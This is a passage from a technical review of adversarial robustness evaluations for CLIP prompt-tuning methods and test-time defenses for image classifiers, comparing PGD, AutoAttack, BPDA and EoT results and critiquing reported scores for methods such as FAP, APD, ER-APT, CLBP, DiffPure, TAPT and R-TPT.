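The baselines in Wang and colleagues' paper on TAPT provide the most useful comparison. They trained three kinds of fixed prompt on 16 images per ImageNet class, using two-step PGD with steps of 1/255. One kind was visual only. The other two combined visual and text prompts, either sharing them between the encoders ("joint") or learning them separately ("independent"). The table gives each prompt's average robust accuracy (%) over ImageNet and ten other datasets, and its gain over undefended CLIP in percentage points.

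| Image encoder | Prompt | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 4.5 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Visual | 20.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Joint | 22.0 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Independent | 22.7 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 3.6 | 0.1 | – | – |
| ViT-B/32 | Visual | 20.7 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
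| ViT-B/32 | Joint | 21.1 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | Independent | 20.8 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 10.9 |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack cuts measured robustness by about half on ViT-B/32 and by between a fifth and a third on ViT-B/16. The two encoders look about equally robust under PGD, but ViT-B/16 is 4.5 to 6 points ahead under AutoAttack.

Gains from prompting shrink less than robustness scores when AutoAttack replaces PGD, because PGD also overstated the robustness of undefended CLIP. With ViT-B/16, a visual prompt adds 16.3 points under PGD and 16.2 under AutoAttack. With ViT-B/32, only a little over 60% of the gain remains under AutoAttack.

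### FAP at larger budgets

Four other papers ran at least part of AutoAttack on their prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested FAP, their few-shot method that computes the text prompt from the visual one, and Luo and colleagues tested Adversarial Prompt Distillation (APD). Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, present ER-APT, which trains on a more varied set of attacked images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, present CLBP, which adjusts its prompts to each image. The tests differ enough that the scores are not directly comparable:

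| Method | Image encoder | Training data | Training budget | Attacks run | Test budget | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Not stated for this test; usually 1/255 | APGD-CE and APGD-DLR | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 | 11 datasets |
| APD | ViT-B/16 | Each test dataset | 1/255 | AutoAttack, no subset named | 1/255 | 11 datasets |
| ER-APT | ViT-B/32 | Each test dataset | 1/255 | All four | 1/255 | 11 datasets |
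| CLBP | Probably ViT-B/32 | Not stated for this test | 1/255 | APGD-CE and APGD-DLR | 4/255 | Textures (DTD) |

FAP trains on clean and attacked images together, with the loss

$$L = L_{CE}(x) + \lambda\,\big(\cos(z,\tilde z)+1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

Here z and p are the embedding and class probabilities of the clean image, and z̃ and p̃ are those of the attacked image. The KL term rewards the model for making the same prediction on both images, which is common in adversarial training. The cosine term is more surprising because it rewards the model for moving the two embeddings apart. Zhou and colleagues added it after noticing that some attacked images had almost the same embeddings as the clean ones. They concluded that the model was lowering its loss by making the training attacks weak, and so learning little about strong ones. Under PGD, the cosine term raised robust accuracy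 from 37.7% to 39.2% on the classes seen in training and from 21.2% to 23.7% on new ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared FAP with three earlier prompt designs they adapted for adversarial training. AdvVP learns a visual prompt and keeps the text prompt handwritten. AdvVLP learns visual and text prompts separately, and AdvMaPLe computes the visual prompt from the text prompt. The next table shows their averages, in percent, under AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, beside the PGD averages Jia and colleagues list for the same methods.

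| Method | PGD-100, 1/255 | APGD pair, 1/255 | APGD pair, 2/255 | APGD pair, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 13.56 | 12.52 | 5.46 | 1.99 |
| AdvVLP | 23.25 | 16.98 | 13.95 | 9.43 |
| AdvMaPLe | 23.93 | 17.40 | 14.27 | 9.56 |
| FAP | 24.23 | 17.41 | 14.45 | 10.23 |
| AdvVLP with FAP's loss | – | 17.77 | 15.07 | 10.71 |

Under AutoAttack, FAP loses 28% of its PGD score at 1/255, and its robust accuracy falls to 10.23% at 4/255. Handwritten prompts on the hardened TeCoA encoder scored 10.3% at 4/255 in Li and colleagues' tests, though only under PGD. FAP is also less accurate on clean images, averaging 47.8% compared with 61.9% for undefended CLIP.

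Robustness disappears almost completely on some datasets, which the averages don't show. FAP's robust accuracy at 1/255 falls from 9.97% under PGD to 1.17% under the APGD pair on the satellite photographs of EuroSAT, and from 11.80% to 4.95% on car models.

These figures may still be too high because the evaluation left out FAB and Square, so images that only those attacks would have broken count as correct. AdvVLP has much the same design as the independent prompts of Wang and colleagues, who presumably ran all four AutoAttack attacks, since they named no subset. On the same ViT-B/32 encoder, accuracy fell to 11.0% with their prompts but only to 16.98% with AdvVLP. The missing attacks may explain part of that difference, but the two teams also trained their prompts differently.

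### Which method is best, and how good is it?

A claim that a method "still outperforms" its rivals under AutoAttack can be true even when all of them have lost a large part of their robustness. FAP stays ahead of AdvMaPLe in the table above, but its lead at 1/255 shrinks from 0.30 points under PGD to 0.01 under the APGD pair, which is effectively a tie. Its lead over AdvVP is more convincing, although it drops from 10.7 points to 4.9.

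Switching from PGD to AutoAttack can also change which prompts rank higher. With ViT-B/16, Wang and colleagues' joint prompts beat visual-only prompts by 1.2 points under PGD but trail them by 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

APD has the best evidence that its lead survives AutoAttack. It uses two copies of CLIP, both with learned visual and text prompts. The teacher copy learns from clean images, and the student learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images. The teacher also adjusts toward the student, so its predictions are easier to match. On ViT-B/16 at 1/255, APD scored 48.38% under PGD, compared with 45.25% for FAP. Luo and colleagues report that all the methods lost a lot of robustness under AutoAttack, but APD's average lead over FAP was 3.42 points, slightly more than the 3.13 under PGD. APD also came first on ten of the eleven datasets.

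These PGD scores for APD and FAP are about twice those of Wang and colleagues' prompts on the same encoder, but they are not directly comparable because the training data differed. Luo and colleagues trained on 16 images per class from each dataset they tested on, while Wang and colleagues trained only on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. Luo and colleagues also tried larger perturbation budgets, though only with PGD, and robust accuracy fell sharply even though they raised the training budget to match.

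### Why text prompts fail on their own

In Luo and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/16, adversarially trained text prompts had 74.42% accuracy on clean images but only 3.86% under PGD-100 at 1/255. Adding distillation raised accuracy under attack only to 4.11%. Visual prompts reached 39.72% under the same attack, and visual and text prompts together reached 43.78%. Under AutoAttack, the text prompts' accuracy was close to zero on many datasets.

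These results make sense because a text prompt changes only the class vectors. Write Δ for the shift that an attack causes in the image embedding, and let d again be the difference between the class vectors for dog and cat. CLIP prefers "dog" as long as

$$(z+\Delta)\cdot d>0$$

The defender can change d, but z and Δ come from the frozen image encoder. The defender therefore has to find a direction for d along which dogs and cats lie far apart and the attacker can move the embedding only a little. Making d longer doesn't help, because doubling it turns a lead of 0.02 into 0.04 but also doubles the amount the attack subtracts, say from 0.03 to 0.06.

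An adversarially trained encoder can have such directions, which is why Li and colleagues' text prompts helped there. On standard CLIP, an attack can move the embedding of a dog picture to where cat pictures normally lie. Any text prompt that labels the attacked picture "dog" would then also label many real cats "dog".

A text prompt can make predictions insensitive to an attack by giving every class nearly the same vector, but this also makes them insensitive to the image. Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of failure in training when they computed the visual prompt from the text prompt. The robustness loss dropped to zero early on, while the loss on clean images stayed high. They fixed it by computing the text prompt from the visual prompt instead.

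Text prompts trained on one dataset can make CLIP less accurate and less robust on others. Jia and colleagues trained APT, Li and colleagues' method, on ImageNet with the standard ViT-B/32 encoder, then tested it on ImageNet and the ten other datasets. Average clean accuracy was 15.53%, compared with 61.91% for undefended CLIP. PGD robustness was 1.57%, compared with 4.26%.

Luo and colleagues' text prompts kept 38.03% accuracy under PGD with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, which seems to contradict these findings. They attribute the result to a more robust encoder, but it is more likely that PGD failed to find adversarial examples that would fool the model. Zhang and colleagues found that undefended CLIP with ViT-L/14 had 0.0% accuracy on pet breeds under AutoAttack, yet the text prompts scored 38.1% on the same dataset under PGD. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16.

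### Do fixed prompts obfuscate gradients?

Zhou and colleagues run only the two APGD attacks because, they argue, adversarial prompt tuning does not rely on obfuscated gradients. The structure of a fixed prompt gives good reason to think so. After training, the prompt is a set of constants, so it adds no random choices, steps without a usable derivative or optimization at test time, which are the usual sources of obfuscation.

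Most of the results are consistent with gradients being useful to the attacker. In all six of Wang and colleagues' baselines, average accuracy was higher under the black-box attack DI than under white-box PGD, as expected if gradients help. For visual prompts on ViT-B/16, it was 27.6% under DI and 20.8% under PGD. FAP's accuracy under the APGD pair also falls on every dataset with each increase in the perturbation budget. APGD itself relies on gradients, so the extra errors it finds show that the gradients were useful and that PGD missed those errors because of how it searches.

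But this doesn't justify leaving out Square, because Square is the only AutoAttack component that uses no gradients. If it succeeded on many images where both APGD attacks failed, that would be evidence of gradient obfuscation. Zhou and colleagues skipped this check because they had already assumed the result.

Training can also produce misleading gradients even when the model has no unusual components. A prompt trained against two-step PGD can lower its loss by making those two steps fail, even if stronger attacks would still succeed. The shortcut that Zhou and colleagues noticed suggests that this can happen.

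The ViT-L/14 results most need testing with a stronger attack. In Luo and colleagues' tests, FAP's accuracy under PGD rose from 45.25% on ViT-B/16 to 69.95% on ViT-L/14. A transfer attack on the larger encoder left 72.75%, so full access to the model lowered accuracy by less than three more points. On ViT-B/16 the difference was almost 15 points. On food pictures with ViT-L/14, the two attacks left 67.7% and 67.4%. These small gaps don't prove that the gradients are misleading, but 100 steps of PGD should usually lower accuracy further below a transfer attack's result than this. Until someone runs AutoAttack on these models, the 70% figure is a poor guide to their robustness.

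### ER-APT's AutoAttack scores cannot be right as bounds

ER-APT assumes that ordinary PGD produces too narrow a range of attacks for training. For each training image, Jia and colleagues keep nine perturbations. They take a gradient step on each, select the three with the highest loss, and create new perturbations by adding noise to those three or blending them in pairs. They also adjust the balance between clean accuracy and robustness during training. Training took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as for FAP, and the average PGD score improved by 1.61 points when they trained on each test dataset.

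Jia and colleagues report even higher accuracy under AutoAttack, averaging 40.74% for ER-APT and 37.45% for FAP, with all four attacks at 1/255. But Liu and colleagues list an average of only 34.61% for FAP under PGD-100 in the same setting. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD does, and on some datasets the discrepancy is much larger. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues report 41.87% for FAP under AutoAttack, while PGD leaves 22.90%.

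Zhou and colleagues report a score of 13.95% for FAP on ImageNet, with the same encoder, budget and number of training images per class. They ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and adding the other two cannot raise the score. Jia and colleagues must therefore have used a different setup or made an error. Until someone explains the difference between the two FAP scores, the 3.29-point lead over FAP that Jia and colleagues report under AutoAttack is not good evidence for ER-APT.

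### CLBP: a prompt that moves

CLBP has by far the highest scores of these methods, but its prompt is not fixed. It computes visual prompts from the class texts, runs the image encoder with them, and uses the resulting embedding to adjust the text prompt for each image. It also averages predictions over 32 randomly altered views of the image. With 16 training images per class, Liu and colleagues report 65.08% average robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255, nearly twice FAP's 34.61%.

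Much of this lead may come from the random views. Liu and colleagues removed the two prompt adapters and the fixed text that anchors them, the components CLBP is named for, and the remaining model still scored 84.46% on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. The full method scored 92.01% and FAP scored 67.33%, so about 17 points of CLBP's 25-point lead over FAP on this dataset remained without those components.

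Running the same PGD attack from eight starting points instead of one cut robust accuracy at 1/255 from 85.2% to 54.9% on pet breeds and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures. Part of the drop may come from chance rather than a better search, because eight starts also give a randomized model eight chances to make a mistake. Either way, the single-start scores that Liu and colleagues use in their main comparison are far too high as estimates of worst-case robustness.

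Their AutoAttack test covers only textures at 4/255 and again uses only the APGD pair. CLBP kept 31.86% accuracy and FAP kept 10.47%. The FAP figure matches to the second decimal the result from Zhou and colleagues, whose model learned its prompts from ImageNet alone. The comparison is therefore fair only if CLBP was not trained on textures either.

Liu and colleagues also tried EoT with PGD, averaging the gradient over four random draws at each step. Accuracy on textures fell to 28.72%, lower than under the APGD pair. They argue that CLBP's robustness doesn't come from gradient obfuscation, because CLBP did better than another test-time defense under this attack. But doing better than another defense doesn't show that the attack was close to the worst case for CLBP, and four draws may be too few for a model that averages 32 random views.

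## What did the study of adaptive defenses for image classifiers find?

CLBP performs much of its computation separately for each test image. Researchers had already tried this idea on ordinary image classifiers, and in 2022 Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defenses. All nine were less robust than reported. Five of them ran on top of an already robust classifier, and none of those five made it more robust.

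### Two kinds of adaptation

Seven of the nine defenses purify the input. They alter each image at test time to try to undo the attacker's changes, then pass it to a classifier with fixed weights. The other two adapt the model and leave the image unchanged. Test-time prompt tuning belongs with these two because it changes the prompt.

There was some reason to expect adaptation to work, because an adaptive model can adjust to each image, while a static model must handle every image with the same weights. Adaptation had already helped with natural damage such as image corruption. But it can also obfuscate gradients, and it slows each prediction, which makes the defense harder to test.

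Croce and colleagues gave the attacker white-box access to the classifier, any helper network and the adaptation procedure, but not to the defense's random draws. The table shows robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except where noted. Inference time is per prediction, relative to the static model.

| Defense | What it adapts | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Inference cost |
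|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | Image | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary | Image | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-purifier | Image | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal (batches of 50 images) | Image | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255) | Model | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| SOAP | Image | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
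| ATLD+ | Image | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| ADP | Image | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The smaller batches may have weakened contrastive reversal, which was originally tested on batches of 512 images. The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the defense, whose designers had reported 50%.

In the first five rows, the static model was already robust, and adaptation either made no difference or lowered accuracy by 1 to 5.5 points. The last four defenses added some robustness to static models that had almost none. Croce and colleagues call these improvements minor, which is fair for three of the defenses, but ADP gained 33.7 points. Even so, the static model that Hedge Defense builds on reached 63.0% at the same budget without adaptation.

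AID-purifier mostly made up for a poor classifier. On a dataset of house numbers, its static model scored only 10.5%, while the full defense scored 29.1% under a direct attack and 25.0% when the attack used more steps and restarts. Standard adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same dataset.

### Closed-loop control: attack the adapted model

The closed-loop defense, by Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), is based on the idea that an attacked image's internal activations drift away from those of normal images. At test time, it adds offsets to each layer's output, using gradient descent to choose offsets that move the activations closer to a simpler space learned from training images.

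The defense's designers tested it only with attacks on the static model. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to drive the offsets to zero and the gradient through the optimization was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues counter that the defense can fail with nonzero offsets and that an attacker can approximate the gradient.

They did this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The simplest case is a preprocessor g that changes an image only slightly before a classifier f labels it. If g has no usable derivative, BPDA treats it as if it returned its input unchanged, but only when computing the gradient:

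$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose g rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth, so 0.43 becomes 0.4. Raising the pixel a tiny amount still gives 0.4, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. With BPDA, each attack step goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the image through the real rounding step and the classifier, and computes the loss.
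2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image, where the pixel is 0.4.
3. The attacker applies that gradient to the original pixel, 0.43, as though no rounding had taken place.

If the gradient points toward a brighter pixel, a few steps raise its value past 0.45, so it rounds to 0.5. This takes a change of just over 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), but rounding turns it into a change of 0.1.

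The attacker can also use a smooth function that imitates the real step more closely. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack far weaker or useless, because the attacker was then optimizing against a different model. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients.

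Croce and colleagues attacked closed-loop control by letting the defense choose its offsets for the current image, then computing the gradient of the final prediction with those offsets held fixed. They used the gradient to change the image and let the defense choose new offsets. This gradient ignores how the offsets respond to each pixel, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work. With the same 20 PGD steps, robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD lowered it to 5.6%.

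### SOAP: follow the whole purification path

SOAP, by Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020), assumes that a classifier should give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. It adjusts the image in five steps to make the outputs agree. It repeats this with eleven limits on how much the image may change and keeps the adjusted image whose outputs agree best.

The reported 51.02% came from a one-step FGSM attack that was crafted on the static model and then transferred to the defended one. FGSM often beat PGD in the original tests, which was one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed.

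Treating the whole purification as a single step that changes nothing would give the attacker a gradient only at the final image. Croce and colleagues instead took the classifier's gradient at each intermediate image and averaged them. If purification turns x₀ into x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, the attack direction is roughly

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_{x_t}L\big(f(x_t),y\big)$$

This pushes the image toward the wrong class at every stage of purification, so the attack depends less on predicting exactly where purification will end. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%. The defense made each prediction 518 times slower and raised accuracy by less than four points.

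### Anti-Adversary: ask only for the label

Anti-Adversary (Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. If the classifier labels an attacked picture of a dog as a cat, the defense increases its confidence in "cat". Apart from rare numerical accidents, the label never changes, so the defense cannot correct errors.

The defense keeps every label but pushes the confidence close to 100% almost everywhere. That saturates the softmax, so attacks on the cross-entropy loss stall, and even attacks that use only the output probabilities get little information from them. This explains how the defense's reported robust accuracy could be as high as 79.2%.

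Croce and colleagues got around this with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, the defended and static models both had 66.6% accuracy. A transfer attack from the static model left both at 63.7%. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks and reported 86.0% for both models. Clean accuracy was 88.0%, so those attacks had barely worked even on the static model.

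### ADP: use the real gradient, and average it

ADP, by Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), makes ten copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and cleans each one in ten steps, using a network that estimates how to make a noisy image look more natural. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over the ten cleaned copies.

The defense's designers had already tested it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces the cleaning steps with an approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation was unnecessary because every cleaning step is an ordinary network computation with a usable derivative, so an attacker can compute the gradient directly. Using BPDA was part of the problem with the test because it made the attack less accurate.

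The random noise still makes each gradient unreliable. Expectation over transformation (EoT), which Athalye and colleagues applied to randomized defenses, deals with this by attacking the average loss over the random draws t. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

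The attacker averages over N runs of the defense at each step, with new draws every time.

With few draws, PGD can move many pixels the wrong way. For example, brightening a pixel might raise the loss at an average rate of 0.2, while the measured rate varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one draw gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 4 draws raises this to 66%, 20 draws to 81%, and 200 draws to more than 99%.

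Croce and colleagues used 200 draws and only ten APGD steps. ADP's robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7%.

### Why AutoAttack can look weaker than PGD

Several of the original papers ran AutoAttack on the static model and then tested the resulting images on the defended one. These scores were misleading because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image if it finds no change that fools the static model or if the static model already misclassified the image.

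AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged when it fails to fool the model. This is harmless when testing the static model itself, but in a transfer attack it means that many of the supposedly attacked images are clean. SODEF's static model kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, so more than half of the transferred images were unchanged.

The best attempt on each image can be useful even if it failed against the static model. It may have brought the image close to the boundary with another class, and the defense's own adjustments may then push it across. Some of AutoAttack's successes may not transfer to the adaptive defense, because AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the static model and doesn't try to move the image further into the wrong class.

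Croce and colleagues repeated the test with APGD and always transferred the images that reached the highest loss. SODEF scored 60.9% with AutoAttack's images and 52.2% with APGD's. It therefore appears to add 7 points of robustness to its static model when tested with AutoAttack's images, but to remove almost 2 when tested with APGD's.

The same setting affected at least two other defenses. In its original evaluation, contrastive reversal scored 67.79% under transferred AutoAttack but 63.83% under the simpler Carlini–Wagner attack. Hedge Defense scored 69.2% when Croce and colleagues kept the default setting and 65.9% when they transferred the highest-loss images instead. An attack that also took the defense into account lowered its score to 61.0%.

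### The six recommendations

No single attack was best against all nine defenses, so Croce and colleagues did not propose a standard test. They recommend six steps, which also apply to prompts that adapt at test time:

1. Transfer attacks from the static model, and consider other source models too. Pass on the highest-loss image even if the attack failed.
2. Run black-box attacks such as Square and RayS on both versions to check that the defense really improves on the static model.
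3. Attack the complete defense with strong white-box methods wherever possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was usually reliable.
4. If gradients fail, combine APGD with BPDA and try more than one approximation, including the intermediate results of the optimization.
5. If the defense is random, use EoT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it does better than the general ones.

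When an adaptive attack is no stronger than a transfer attack, that can be a sign that the adaptive attack needs work. The original evaluation of AID-purifier included an adaptive attack with this problem. A direct attack with APGD and BPDA later reduced accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% under the transfer attack.

Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defenses promising. They say their results do not rule out the whole idea, and nine defenses are indeed too few to do so. They suggest that a defender's extra computation could be worthwhile if it forces the attacker to use even more. But the slowest defense in the table was also the least robust, so extra computation alone does not make a defense robust.

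### Have later defenses held up?

The best-studied successors use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. These purifiers add enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then use the model to recover a clean image. DiffPure, the best known of these, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

DiffPure's original test used an approximate gradient, because computing the exact one in the usual way requires storing every intermediate result, which takes too much memory. The test instead used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Errors in that solution weaken the attack.

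Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the noise in fewer, larger steps when computing the gradient, so they could differentiate through every step directly. With PGD and EoT, this cut DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient with less memory by saving only the image at each step and recalculating the rest when needed. Accuracy fell to 42.75%.

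Testing with BPDA would have given a very different result. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against this attack, which treats purification as a step that changes nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation is reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly as it was, but not for a diffusion purifier, which makes substantial changes even to clean images.

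Lee and Kim also tested two of the defenses from the 2022 study. ADP scored 33.48%, almost exactly what Croce and colleagues had found. SODEF fell to 49.28% under a direct attack, further below its static model than in the 2022 study.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

A randomized purifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its score depends on how the evaluator combines repeated runs. If each run is correct 90% of the time, ten runs are all correct only 35% of the time, but a majority vote over the ten is almost always correct.

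In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that a defense should fail on an image if it makes an error in any of several runs, because an attacker trying to log in, for instance, can keep resubmitting the same image. They found that 46.3% of attacked images fooled DiffPure on some runs but not others. But counting any error also includes errors that no attacker caused. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images fell from an average of 90.98% to 76.56% when a single error counted as a failure.

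Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report both this measure and a majority vote. They also found mistakes in earlier programs that were supposed to compute exact gradients. One was a rounding problem that made the diffusion model run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Here are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Evaluation | Gradient | How it treats randomness | Robust accuracy |
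|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint method | Single run | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer denoising steps | Mean of five evaluations | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 runs | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any error in 10 runs counts | 17.19% |

The last row measures something different from the two above it, so the drop to 17.19% does not mean that the attack became that much stronger. When the defender can combine several runs, the estimates agree fairly well at around 40%. This is still a large gain for a classifier with no robustness training of its own, but it is far below the original claim. It is also well below the 63.0% that Croce and colleagues measured for a static model, although the tests used different images and classifiers.

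Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from unpredictability. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that the purifiers did little to remove attackers' changes when the attackers knew the random draws in advance. Kassis and colleagues also beat the majority vote with smooth changes spread over neighboring pixels, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%. Their attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result is not comparable with those in the table.

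Other purifiers have fared worse than DiffPure. MimicDiffusion builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy against an attack that omitted them. When Kassis and colleagues included them, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote and 2.73% when any error counted as a failure.

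Du and colleagues found a similarly large drop for a defense that purifies each image in 1,500 noisy steps. Hill, one of the three researchers, had helped design the defense. They retrained it with smoother activation functions so that exact gradients would work properly. The retrained defense scored 49.8% under BPDA with EoT but 6.08% under the exact attack.

More elaborate attacks have not always been better, and in one case computing the gradient correctly mattered more than using a special technique. *DiffHammer* argues that EoT can fail when different runs have different weak points, because their gradients partly cancel, so its attack concentrates on runs that share a weakness. When Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with corrected gradients, it did about as well as ordinary AutoAttack on DiffPure. It did worse on another purifier, GDMP, where it left 25.39% accuracy under a majority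 vote, compared with 16.8% for AutoAttack.

Evaluators can also understate robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected their first results because a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. With the bug fixed, the defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 62% to 11%. The defense combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and uses no test-time optimization, so the result shows that randomness and averaging alone can cause an attack to miss adversarial examples.

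Some newer defenses faced tougher tests from the start. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) extends Croce and colleagues' approach to nine attacks and counts an image as correct only if the defense classifies it correctly under all nine. *TARO* (2026) presents a purifier that is much more robust than DiffPure under the smooth-change attack from *DiffBreak*. However, the purifier's designers ran that test themselves, and MimicDiffusion's 92.67% also came from its designers' own adaptive attack.

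## What do the reported scores of test-time prompt tuning measure?

TAPT and R-TPT, the two leading methods of 2025, adjust CLIP's prompt for every test image. Their reported robust accuracy averages 41 to 54% on tests where undefended CLIP scores close to zero. The researchers tested both methods by attacking a static model, then running the defense on the finished images. The scores therefore measure how well each defense withstands attacks on the model before it adapted. Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from a vote over altered copies of the image rather than from the adjusted prompt.

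### How TAPT adjusts the prompt

Wang and colleagues start TAPT from prompts they have already trained on attacked ImageNet images. They also store the mean and variance of CLIP's internal features on ImageNet, layer by layer, once with these robust prompts and once with prompts trained on clean images. TAPT then handles each test image as follows:

1. It makes 63 copies by random cropping and flipping. With the original, that gives 64 views.
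2. It computes class probabilities for every view and keeps the tenth with the lowest entropy, about six views.
3. It computes a loss on the kept views and takes one gradient step on the prompt.
4. It classifies the image with the new prompt, then resets the prompt for the next image.

The loss has three parts:

$$L_{TAPT}=H(\bar p)+\alpha L_{adv}+(1-\alpha)L_{clean}$$

H(p̄) is the entropy of the average prediction over the kept views, also called the marginal entropy. It is low when the views agree on a class and are confident about it. The other two parts compare the views' features with the stored values. For the robust prompts, with N layers,

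$$L_{adv}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\left(\lVert\mu_l-\mu_l^{adv}\rVert_1+\lVert\sigma_l^2-\sigma_l^{2,adv}\rVert_1\right)$$

where μ_l and σ_l² are the mean and variance at layer l. L_clean has the same form with the clean values. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5, which has a side effect they don't discuss. If the two stored means for some feature are 0.2 and 0.5, every value between them gives the same loss, 0.15, while 0.7 gives 0.35. The alignment therefore pulls on a feature only when it falls outside the range between its two stored values.

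The single step is small because the optimizer, AdamW, initially moves each number in the prompt by roughly the learning rate, here 0.0005, regardless of the gradient's size. The whole procedure adds 0.1 to 0.17 seconds per image.

### How R-TPT sharpens each view and takes a vote

Sheng and colleagues tune only the text prompt, which starts as "a photo of a". They make the views with AugMix, a standard method that blends several altered versions of an image, and also keep the views with low entropy. But they argue that marginal entropy is the wrong thing to minimize when the image is adversarial.

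Their argument rests on splitting it in two. Let B be the set of kept views and p^b the prediction for view b. Since p̄ is the average of the p^b, the sum in H(p̄) can run over the views, and writing log p̄ as log p^b − log(p^b/p̄) gives

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\Big(H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\Big)$$

The first term is the pointwise entropy, which is low when each view's prediction is confident. The KL term measures how far each view's prediction is from the average, so minimizing it makes the predictions more similar.

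Suppose an attacked picture of a dog has two kept views. CLIP gives 99% to "cat" on the original and 70% to "dog" on a crop that has weakened the attack, so the average is 64.5% "cat". The marginal entropy is 0.65, of which 0.33 is pointwise entropy and 0.32 is the KL term. Lowering the marginal entropy makes the average more certain, which pushes the crop toward "cat". Lowering the crop's own entropy pushes it toward "dog" instead. The original still pulls the shared prompt toward "cat", but its pull on the scores is only about a quarter as strong as the crop's because it is already so certain.

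Sheng and colleagues therefore drop the KL term and take one step on the pointwise entropy alone. This makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts for each view, so it helps only if the attack fails on most of the crops.

They then let all the views vote, including those they left out of the tuning. Each view gets a reliability score, its average cosine similarity to its K nearest neighbors among the views:

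$$r_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in\mathcal N_i}\cos(z_i,z_k)$$

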